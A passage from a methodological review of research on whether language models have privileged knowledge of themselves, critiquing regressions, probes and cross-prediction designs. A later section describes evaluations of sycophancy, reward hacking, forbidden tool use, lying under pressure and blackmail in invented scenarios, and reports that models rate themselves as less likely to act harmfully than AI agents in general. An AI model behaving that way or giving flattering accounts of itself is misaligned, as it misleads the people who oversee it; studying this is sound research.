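|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (β) | 0.103 | 0.396 | 0.834 | 0.491 | 0.561 |
| Seed copies | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Base and instruction-trained | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Same family | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Other | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.089 |

No pair type has a negative coefficient. The coefficients for "same family" and "other" are significantly positive in all five columns, so self pairs did worse than would be predicted from their similarity. The coefficients for seed copies and for base and instruction-trained versions are not significant.

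### Extending the line to similarity 1

Every self pair has a similarity of exactly 1, so only pairs of different models determine β. The regression estimates the same-model effect by extending the line fitted to those pairs to a similarity of 1 and comparing the self pairs with the line's value there.

For unrelated models, this is a long extrapolation. Correlations for "other" pairs were 0.03 below those for self pairs before controlling for similarity and 0.05 above them afterwards. If both regressions used the same pairs, these figures imply that "other" pairs had an average similarity of about 0.2. At a slope of 0.10, raising similarity from 0.2 to 1 should raise the correlation by 0.08. The actual difference was 0.03, and the remaining 0.05 is the coefficient in the table. If the slope were below about 0.04, the coefficient would be negative, which would favour privileged access.

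The slope fell to 0.03 when Song and colleagues repeated the grammar analysis with only the largest models. The coefficients for "same family" and "other" were −0.02 and −0.015, and none of the three estimates was significant. Song and colleagues also note that the effect of similarity in the full analysis came mostly from dissimilar models, which is a reason to doubt that the same straight line holds when similarity is near 1.

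A more basic problem is that some kinds of privileged access would produce no same-model effect at all. Suppose that A's answers are its own direct scores plus random noise, so that A really does report on itself, though badly. The noise has nothing to do with B, so

corr(A's answers, B's scores) = similarity(A, B) × corr(A's answers, A's scores)

If A's answers correlate at 0.25 with its own scores, they correlate at 0.15 with the scores of a model whose similarity to A is 0.6, and at 0.05 with those of a model whose similarity is 0.2. All three points, including the self pair, lie on one straight line, so the same-model term would be zero even though A's answers came only from A's own probabilities.

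The data rule out this extreme case. The fitted correlation for self pairs in the grammar experiment is about 0.135, so in this case "other" pairs should have averaged about 0.03, but they averaged about 0.105. Most of what the answers contain must be common to many models. But a smaller private part of the answers would add to the slope rather than the same-model term, so the regression could not distinguish it from the effect of shared training.

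An encompassing regression on individual items could test whether A's answers reflect its own scores or only what all the models have in common. It would predict A's direct scores from B's direct scores and A's answers. As a placebo, the answers of a third model, C, would replace A's. Suppose each pair of models has a similarity of 0.6, and each model answers with its own scores plus noise, as above. With all variables standardised, A's answers get a weight of 0.16 and C's get 0.06. If the answers reflected only what the models have in common, and A and C answered equally well, the two weights would be the same.

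### Too few models, and too closely linked

With 21 models there are 441 ordered pairs, but only 21 of them pair a model with itself. The 441 correlations are also far from independent, because each model appears in many of them. If one model is unusually good at answering the questions, all 21 correlations that use its answers are higher.

Political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, derived standard errors that allow for correlation between any two pairs with a member in common. Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, applied them to six years of articles in a leading journal and found that the corrected standard errors were on average about twice the published ones. Doubling the standard errors in the grammar regression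 would reduce the *t*-statistic for the "other" coefficient to between 1.3 and 1.6, which is not significant. It would then be doubtful both that self pairs do worse than expected and that the study rules out a modest advantage.

The correction needs more models. In simulations by Aronow and colleagues, it was reliable with about 50 to 100 units. It also assumes that pairs that share no model are independent, which is unlikely for, say, a small Llama paired with a small Qwen and a large Llama paired with a large Qwen.

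A permutation test on the seed copies would avoid these standard errors. If three copies of a model are interchangeable, there are six equally likely ways to match their answers to their direct scores, and the correct matching should give the highest correlations one time in six. With three copies at each of two sizes, there are 36 ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.028.

### How close are the twins?

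Song and colleagues separately compared the OLMo models, using three seed copies and a final version at each of two sizes. The coefficient for self pairs ranged from −0.011 to 0.008 across the sets of items and was never significant (all *p* > 0.25). They consider this strong support for their conclusion.

In the main text they describe the copies as different random initialisations of the same model, which would mean separate training runs from the start. But Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) write in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, their report on how OLMo 2 was made, that they trained the smaller model once on 3.9 trillion tokens, then ran a final stage of 50 billion tokens three times with the data in different orders. The copies therefore differ only in the last 1.3% of their training. The final version is an average of the copies' weights, so it was compared with the models it was made from.

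When twins are this similar, self-prediction can add little. If their similarity were 0.95 and A's answers correlated at 0.15 with its own scores, the noisy self-report described above would give A an advantage over its twin of only 0.0075. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an advantage of that size. For random words, the coefficient of 0.008 and its *p*-value imply a 95% confidence interval that extends above 0.02.

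Near-identical models from separate training runs could differ more. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a set of models with ten complete training runs at each of five sizes.

### Choosing a comparator

Outsiders normally may not run the target on the test prompt, but running a twin that shares 99% of the target's training is close to doing so. The twin may have the same information as the target, so comparing the two can miss access that ordinary outsiders lack. Comparing the target with a very different model can lead to the opposite error, because the target may do better only because it resembles itself more than the other model does.

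| Comparator | If the self-prediction adds information | If it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Seed twin | The target has information about details that differ even between twins | The target does not report those details, but may still know things that unrelated models cannot learn |
| Family member | The target has information its relatives lack, unless it merely resembles itself more | The information is common to the family, and may or may not be available outside it |
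| Stranger | The cause could be privileged information, resemblance or a weak outsider | Even an unrelated model can obtain the information |

The choice of comparison model can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns in its internal activity that respond to particular kinds of text, such as city names. On features held out from training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3-8B, which is from a different model family, scored 70, and the older Llama-3-8B scored 77. On a harder test that used complete internal states, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50, Qwen3-8B 21 and Llama-3-8B 49. Llama-3.1-8B therefore seems to have privileged access when compared with Qwen3-8B, but not when compared with its own predecessor.

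Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better when its internal activity resembles the target's. A different model also has to translate the target's internal states into its own format. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 when it had to learn this translation from scratch and 74 when Li and colleagues trained the translation beforehand, so part of its initial deficit was due to predictor capacity.

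*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful than the replacements for predicting their behaviour. But because the replacements all came from other families, a closely related model's explanations might have worked just as well.

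Finding no advantage over a stranger is more informative, because the comparison already favours the target. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same data about how a target's behaviour would change with its prompt. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Models from different companies can still be similar, however, so measuring similarity is safer than judging it by brand name. Kim and colleagues found two such models, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

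### Why Binder and colleagues found an advantage

Song and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from that of Binder and colleagues. The first is that models may need training before they can use what they know about themselves. The second is that the advantage Binder and colleagues found may come from the predictor's resemblance to the model it predicts, which they controlled for only by giving both predictors the same training examples. In their later study of temperature, Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access in larger models with fine-tuning, which fits the first explanation.

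They also acknowledge that their result is null and that another setting, such as larger commercial models, might give a positive one. They could test only open models because they needed the probabilities of whole sentences. In the online abstract they write that language models "cannot introspect", but the paper claims only that they found no evidence of introspection.

Pasternak (2026) emphasizes the same limit in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* and questions whether the two measurements concern the same knowledge. A model's judgment of a sentence may depend on how it interprets text, while the probability it assigns to the sentence may depend on how it produces text. Pasternak tested 17 newer models on 282 sentence pairs that differed only in which word was stressed, for example with capitals or bold type. When asked to choose, the best model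 was right on 95% of pairs, far more often than its sentence probabilities were. Pasternak suggests that models seldom add such emphasis unprompted, which distorts the probabilities but not the answers. A model could therefore judge the sentences well and still seem to lack insight into itself, because its probabilities partly reflect style, which it was not asked about.

Training seed twins to predict themselves and each other would help separate the two explanations that Song and colleagues give. If training lets a model use private information, each twin should learn to predict itself better than the other twin predicts it, provided the two behave differently often enough for the difference to show. If resemblance produced the earlier advantage, that advantage should almost disappear.

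## Predicting whether one's own answer will be correct

The studies so far asked a model to predict what it would say or which sentence it would prefer. Other researchers have asked models to predict whether their answers will be correct. The outcome *y* is then 1 if the target model answers a question correctly and 0 otherwise. The same questions are hard for most models, so an outsider who knows nothing about the target can still predict many of its failures.

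Two recent papers disagree about whether models have privileged information about their own correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they have little or none. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they have some on factual questions but none on mathematics. Neither paper tests what one forecast adds to the other.

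### Unknown answers and hard questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For each of many trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers from a model, then trained the model to predict from the question alone what share of its answers would be correct. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

They measured success mainly by AUROC (also called AUC), the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the target gets right than to a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their largest model reached 0.864 on new trivia questions, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it might only have learned how hard questions are in general.

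Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection. Model B was trained on one pass through the same collection, mixed with a larger amount of ordinary web text. There were 650 test questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 46.3% on the first group and 40.8% on the second, while B's was 40.9% and 47.7%. Each model was a little more confident on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right.

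However, each model had trained on records of its own successes. If A is good at history and B at sport, A could have learned this from its records, and so could an outsider who had them. Kadavath and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, training both models on both sets of records. Predictors built from A and from B predicted A's correctness equally well (AUROC 0.8633 and 0.8631), but the predictor built from B was better at predicting B's correctness (0.8717 against 0.8460). Averaging the two self-prediction advantages, as for the models of Binder and colleagues, gives an interaction of 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging".

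### No better than a constant guess

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with much larger models. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered questions from the MMLU exam in their own words, and a judge model with access to the correct answers graded their responses. Each model then trained on about 10,000 graded records of its own answers and, separately, on about 10,000 of the other's. The test set had about 3,500 further questions. In the version most relevant here, the predictor saw the question and the target's name but not the target's answer.

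| Predictor | Llama's correctness: accuracy | AUROC | Qwen's correctness: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Always "correct" | 78.3% | 0.5 | 83.5% | 0.5 |

Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take these similar accuracies as evidence that Llama has no special knowledge of its own correctness.

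Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly (last row of the table), though the share may differ slightly among the test questions. Always predicting "correct" would therefore be about as accurate as either model, so the two accuracies are not very informative. The AUROCs show that both models did learn something about which questions Llama gets right, but this rarely lowered their forecasts below 50%, and accuracy changes only when a forecast crosses that threshold.

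Two forecasts can have the same accuracy but no information in common. Suppose a target answers 78% of questions correctly. Its probability of being correct is ten percentage points higher on easy topics and ten points lower on hard ones. Independently, it rises by ten points if the target has memorised the relevant fact and falls by ten if it hasn't. An outsider who knows only the topic will forecast 88% or 68%, and so will a target that can detect only whether it has memorised the fact. Because these forecasts are always above 50%, both predict "correct" every time, and both are right on 78% of questions.

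A forecaster with both pieces of information would give probabilities of 98%, 78% or 58%. These forecasts are much better, with an AUROC of 0.72 instead of 0.65, but accuracy is still 78% because they are all above 50%. The encompassing regression gives each of the original forecasts a weight of 1, which shows that each contains information the other lacks. In the earlier cases, forecasts with equal errors contained different information, but here even combining the forecasts leaves accuracy unchanged.

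Xiao and colleagues mainly wanted the best way to get a reliable confidence score. Equal accuracy is relevant to that goal, because if an outsider predicts as well as the target does, a developer can use either. But their broader claim is about what information the target has, and to support it they would need to combine the forecasts. *Would this change your answer?* has the same gap, because it bases its finding of no privileged access on equal performance alone.

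### Small gaps and noisy training

AUROC is more informative than accuracy here. The next table shows the same crossed comparison for four pairs of models. Two pairs appear twice because their predictors were tested both with and without the target's answer. Each gap is the self-prediction AUROC minus the cross-prediction AUROC. The first row comes from Kadavath and colleagues and the others from Xiao and colleagues.

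| Pair | Answer shown? | Gap for first model | Gap for second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | No | −0.006 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.025 | −0.007 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.042 | −0.032 | 0.005 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | −0.087 | 0.054 | −0.017 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | −0.029 | 0.001 | −0.014 |

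When the predictors could not see the answer, the average gap was positive for all four pairs, which might be a faint sign of self-knowledge. However, Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself without seeing the answer, 0.719 and 0.730, apparently from separate training runs. These differ by about as much as the average gaps, so they would have to repeat the training several times to tell whether the gaps are real.

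The average gap is negative when the predictor can see the target's answer. A model that was confident in a false answer when writing it will probably still be confident when checking it, whereas a different model may detect the mistake. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the exam material. They removed the answers from the other version to reduce this advantage.

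They also tested five small models without any training. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models predicted themselves and 0.694 when they predicted each other. The strength of the predictor mattered far more than whether it was predicting itself. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models, and it predicted Gemma3-4B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.587 when Gemma3-4B predicted its own.

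A cross-predictor can also learn from records of models other than the target. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when trained only on its own record. When the predictor was given the question and the chosen answer, removing the target's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what it had learned applied to models in general. A predictor trained on many models, but built from a model other than the target, would therefore be a demanding baseline for self-prediction.

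### When models fail together

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons like these can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They used *probes* rather than asking models for predictions. A probe is a simple statistical formula that predicts an outcome from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while it processes text.

The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, the researchers took hidden states from the question's last token, before the model began to answer. A *self-probe* predicts the target's correctness from the target's own hidden states. An *outside probe* predicts the same outcome from the hidden states of another model given the same question. The researchers trained both probes on the target's record of right and wrong answers.

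This tests whether the information exists inside the target model, whether or not the model can report it. A researcher with the weights could read the information without asking the model, so the outsiders are people who have the target's record and can run other models but cannot look inside the target.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage, except for Gemma on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models' answers would be correct, so they may simply have represented the questions better.

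Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was responsible. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain a private signal of whether Gemma remembers a fact. When Gemma remembers a fact, Llama usually does too, so a probe can use Gemma's private signal to predict Llama's correctness. That probe might do as well as one that reads Llama's own private signal, and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that neither model had a private signal.

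Other studies confirm that one model's behaviour can tell us a lot about whether another's answers are correct. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) scored models' MMLU answers by whether two large models from other families gave the same answer. For Llama-3-8B, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.759 for a score based on how consistently Llama repeated its own answer. Agreement with the other models was also the better predictor for Mistral-7B (0.820 against 0.699), but not for Phi-3-mini (0.801 against 0.809). Anyone can compute the agreement score by running other models, so it uses only public information.

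To remove the effect of agreement, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where exactly one of the two models was right. They did not retrain the probes on those questions. If they had, an outside probe could have learned to predict the opposite of its own model's result.

Self-probes then beat the best outside probe for all three models on all three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), but had no advantage on either set of mathematical questions (MATH and GSM1K). Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%, which seems to mean that the self-probe closes about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUC. The advantage in AUC was typically 0.02 or 0.03.

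### AUCs close to chance

The level of the scores matters more than the size of the gap. An appendix of *Masked by Consensus* gives each gap both in AUC and as a share of the distance from the best outside probe's AUC to a perfect score, so both AUCs can be calculated. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap was 0.034, or 6.8% of the distance, which makes the distance 0.50. The best outside probe therefore had an AUC of 0.50 and the self-probe 0.53. The table gives the approximate AUC on the disagreements, first for the self-probe and then for the best outside probe. Rounding in the published figures could change these values by about 0.02.

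| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.53, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.54, 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.57, 0.56 |

The self-probes had AUCs between about 0.74 and 0.80 on the full test sets, but some did no better than chance on the disagreements.

These figures average over layers, the successive stages of a model's computation, and the early layers contain little useful information. In the best layers, the self-probes' AUCs on the disagreements were between about 0.53 and 0.59. This analysis also added Qwen-3-32B as a stronger outside model, and the layer-averaged advantage was then significant in seven of the nine cases rather than all nine.

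A little algebra explains why the scores fall so far. Let *p* be the probability that the target is right on a question and *q* the probability that the outside model is right, given everything public. Suppose that the two results are otherwise independent. If exactly one model is right, the odds that it is the target are

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *p*)]

which is the target's odds of being right divided by the outside model's odds. A feature that multiplies both models' odds by the same amount, such as general difficulty, cancels out. A probe that measured general difficulty perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUC of 0.5 on the disagreements.

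Ashuach and colleagues consider whether the self-probes' advantage might come from something other than private knowledge. Disagreements may be unusually hard questions, and that shift in the data might favour self-probes for some other reason. They argue that a general shift should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the outside probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage. But judging by the appendix figures, both got much worse. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 and the best outside probe from about 0.73 to 0.50.

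The outside probe's slightly larger fall is also not clear evidence that the target has privileged information, because the researchers chose the questions based on the outside model's result. That choice puts the outside probe at a disadvantage.

### The uninformed self-probe

Suppose a target model and an outside model answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, only the target is right on 10, and only the outside model is right on the other 10. Suppose also that the outside probe perfectly detects whether its own model will be right, and predicts the same result for the target. Its predictions are correct on the 80 questions where the models are both right or both wrong, and incorrect on the other 20. A self-probe that guesses at random is correct on about half of those 20, so it does much better there even though it has no information about whether the target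 will be right.

Suppose a different self-probe does have information and is right on 70% of the questions in each of the four groups. The last column gives this self-probe's weight, *b*, in a regression of the target's correctness on the self-probe's and the outside probe's predictions for all 100 questions.

| Probe | AUC, all questions | AUC, disagreements | Weight *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside probe | 0.76 | 0 | – |
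| Uninformed self-probe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Informed self-probe | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Ashuach and colleagues are right that agreement can mask self-knowledge. The informed self-probe does worse than the outside probe on the full set, even though it contains information that the outside probe lacks. Their remedy is to compare the probes on the disagreements, but the gap there is not enough to distinguish the informed self-probe from the uninformed one, because both beat the outside probe. The self-probe's own AUC on the disagreements, or its weight in the regression, does distinguish them.

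Real outside probes are less extreme than the one in this example because they train on the target's results and can learn where the target differs from their own model. On the GSM1K disagreements, the outside probes' best layers had AUCs of about 0.61 to 0.68 for the three main targets. But an outside probe that relies even partly on its own model's chance of success will lose accuracy when the researcher keeps only the questions on which the two models' results differ. The actual gaps are so small that a modest loss could account for them.

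The pattern across layers is inconclusive. The self-probe's advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers, became positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this reflects each model retrieving facts from its own memory, which is plausible because models differ in which facts they memorise, while the difficulty of a sum depends mainly on the sum. But the outside model also retrieves facts. As its own chance of success becomes clearer in its later layers, a probe that relies on that signal would be misled more often on the disagreements, which could also increase the self-probe's advantage.

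A self-probe may also measure the model's judgment of its answer instead of the answer's correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where four models confidently misjudged their own answers. Ordinary correctness probes often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong, because the probes were tracking the model's judgment. That judgment might still be privileged information, but it would help predict correctness only when the model's confidence was justified.

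### One regression on every question

Ashuach and colleagues could test for privileged information with the predictions they already have. Their procedure gives every question a *held-out* prediction, meaning one from a probe that did not train on that question. For Llama as the target, with Qwen as the outside model, the encompassing regression would be

Llama correct = *a* + *k* · (Qwen-based prediction) + *b* · (Llama-based prediction) + error

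on all the questions. Agreement between models does not invalidate this regression. If Llama and Qwen usually succeed together, the Qwen-based prediction simply gets more of the credit. The disagreements still influence *b*, but no one has to select questions by their results.

Two noisy measures of the same difficulty would also produce a positive *b*, so the researcher needs a placebo. For Llama, the researcher could replace the Llama-based prediction of its correctness with a Gemma-based one and compare how much each adds. Gemma's hidden states were generally the best at predicting other models' correctness, so Gemma would be a strong placebo for Llama and Qwen. For Gemma itself, the placebo would be weaker unless the researcher used the larger Qwen-3-32B.

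A high AUC for the self-probe on the disagreements would support the same conclusion, although some of it could come from public information. If Llama answers music questions more accurately than Qwen does, an outsider with both models' records could predict that Llama is usually right when they disagree about a song. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem when their models trained on their own records. A good outside predictor should therefore account for the strengths of both models.

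As models become more alike, their disagreements will also become rarer and perhaps more random. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an excess agreement of 0.20 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 0.27 between GPT-5.4 and itself on a repeated prompt. These figures measure agreement in judgments rather than in correctness. But if two models differ little more than two runs of the same model do, most of their disagreements result from random sampling and can't be predicted. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking each model's most probable next token.

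### Ten folds are not ten experiments

Ashuach and colleagues also overstate how certain their gaps are. They divided each dataset into ten parts, or *folds*, trained the probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until every fold had been the test set. This gave ten differences between the self-probe's AUC and the outside probe's. They then applied a paired *t*-test, which treats these differences as independent.

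The differences are not independent, because any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds. If the shared questions happen to favour the self-probe, they will favour it in both tests. The ten differences will then vary less than differences from ten separate experiments would, and the *t*-test will overstate the precision of the result.

Suppose that each difference has variance σ² and that any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + 9ρ)/10, but the *t*-test estimates it as σ²(1 − ρ)/10 on average. The *t*-statistic is therefore too large by a factor of

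√[(1 + 9ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

Even if ρ is only 0.1, this factor is 1.45, and a test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time will do so about 15% of the time. The ten differences cannot be used to estimate ρ, because a chance effect that shifts them all equally looks the same as a real advantage. Ashuach and colleagues' correction for multiple tests does not address this problem.

The nine positive factual results, from three models and three datasets, also overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations. For example, the questions on which Llama and Gemma disagree are the same whichever model is the target, with the right and wrong labels reversed.

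The mathematical results are uncertain because they rest on few questions. GSM1K has about 1,000 questions, and the pairs of models disagree on only 142 to 216 of them, or roughly 14 to 22 per fold. Even with all the folds combined, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, so the test could easily miss a self-probe advantage as large as those on the factual questions. Choosing the best of several outside probes on the same test questions also favours the outside probes, because the best score is partly luck. This bias makes the positive factual results a little more credible and the absence of an advantage in mathematics less credible.

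It would be better to treat questions as the unit of evidence. The researcher would draw questions at random with replacement, recalculate *b* or the difference in AUC on that sample, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much the result varies. Ashuach and colleagues did this for the AUCs of individual probes, so they could extend it to the differences without collecting new data. To account for chance variation from training as well, they would have to draw new training questions and refit both probes each time, which takes little compute because the probes are simple formulas.

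## Predicted and measured behaviour on nine evaluations

People who rely on a model often want to know how often it would, for example, give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict such rates. They compared the self-predictions with several placebo forecasts and ran something close to an encompassing test, which the experiments described so far lacked.

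### Rates instead of single answers

Each evaluation has several *conditions*, each with a measured rate. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is a subject from the MMLU exam. Its rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when the user insists on a different option.

| Evaluation | Measured behaviour | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Favouring one demographic group over another in decisions such as loans | 33 |
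| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points | 23 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 |
| τ²-bench, policy | Changing an airline booking against the airline's rules | 7 |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Handing the customer over to a human | 7 |
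| MASK | Lying under pressure | 9 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die in invented workplace scenarios | 24 |

The twelve model entries came from six companies. Six of the entries were small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with written reasoning and once without.

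Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. Some asked the target model to predict its own rates from a short description of the situation, its measured record or the exact test items. Others asked about AI agents in general, gave the target's record to a different model, or tested the target on newly generated scenarios. Two methods did not use the target. Each method's score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions of one evaluation for one model, averaged over all evaluation-model pairs, which they call cells. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

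They chose the settings for each method on a development set and wrote down 13 expected outcomes, with bounds on their size, before scoring the test set once. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. One of the failures involved a result that looked like self-knowledge from the development data alone. Models' answers fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on Capability. In the test data, these differences were −0.11 and 0.03.

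### The best score that noisy data allow

Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. Neuroscientists use the same idea to judge models of brain activity. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the expected score of the true model on noisy test data.

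If a measured rate is the true rate plus independent noise, the ceiling on the correlation between predicted and measured rates is the square root of the measurement's *reliability*, the share of its variance that comes from the true rates. Suppose a model's true rate of giving in averages 30% across subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each measured rate comes from 20 questions. The true rates have a variance of 0.0225, and sampling adds about 0.0094. The reliability is 0.0225/0.0319 = 0.71, so the ceiling is √0.71 = 0.84.

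A low score is easier to interpret when the highest achievable score is known. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own traits, such as verbosity and guardedness, with human ratings of their behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in those ratings cannot explain the low average.

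Blandfort and Pawar dropped six of their 108 cells because their reliability was below 0.5, and another nine because the model never showed the behaviour in any test condition, so there was no ordering to predict. The second exclusion also discards some correct predictions. On PropensityBench, for example, GPT-5.5 correctly predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool, but every other model made the same prediction about itself, so GPT-5.5's success isn't evidence of special self-knowledge.

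### How much is specific to one model

If all models behave alike, a model has little to know about itself that an outsider could not learn from the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of behaviour as

1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the target's rates and the average rates of the other models in the same conditions, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing by c corrects for noise in the target's rates. Squaring gives the share of reliable variation that the other models' average explains. With r_pool = 0.6 and c = 0.84, the model-specific share is 0.49.

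The estimates range from about 0.04 for Capability to about 0.97 for the τ²-bench policy evaluation. The estimate is about 0.10 for reward hacking, 0.62 for PropensityBench and 0.76 for DiscrimEval. Capability's is low because most models do poorly on the same subjects. Failing to find self-knowledge on Capability is therefore only weak evidence that models lack it, and the same result on DiscrimEval would be much stronger evidence.

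The highest estimate is one of the least certain, because that evaluation has only seven test conditions. With seven conditions, two unrelated sets of rates correlate beyond ±0.4 more than a third of the time. The average r_pool for that evaluation was 0.32 in the development data and −0.09 in the test data. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank the evaluations, and note that the shares depend on which models are in the pool.

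The share is also only an upper limit on private information, because an outsider could learn some model-specific behaviour from the target's own record.

### The same question without the self

Models' self-reports often partly agree with their behaviour. In *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models described how they usually do everyday tasks, for example whether they ask the user questions first. Their descriptions matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choices. But a good description of AI assistants in general might match just as often.

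Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked each question in two forms, one about how often the model itself would act in a certain way and one about how often "capable AI agents in general" would. They also used the other models' answers about themselves as forecasts of the target's behaviour. The table gives the average correlation with the target's measured rates.

| Information given | Target asked about itself | Target asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
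|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the exact items, the difference between the first two columns is −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), so asking the model about itself brought no detectable benefit.

The 0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it comes from an average of many models' answers. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual answers, so the average can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself does, even if each of the other models predicts it worse. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison between single models. They compared each model's answers about itself with its own behaviour and then with every other model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 for the model's own behaviour and 0.25 for the others'. (The first figure differs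 from the 0.24 in the table because this analysis skips constant answers.) As in the crossed design of Binder and colleagues, general differences in how well models predict largely cancel, which leaves an advantage of only 0.02.

A similar swap tested whether models predict better from their own records than from other models' records. In the development data, each of the six smaller models read every model's record and predicted the rest of that model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

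First-person questions changed the level of the answers. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and nine points lower when they saw the exact items. This bias does not affect the correlations, and the constant in an encompassing regression would absorb it. The general question did not give more accurate levels. With the exact items, its average absolute error was 24 points, compared with 23 for the question about the model itself.

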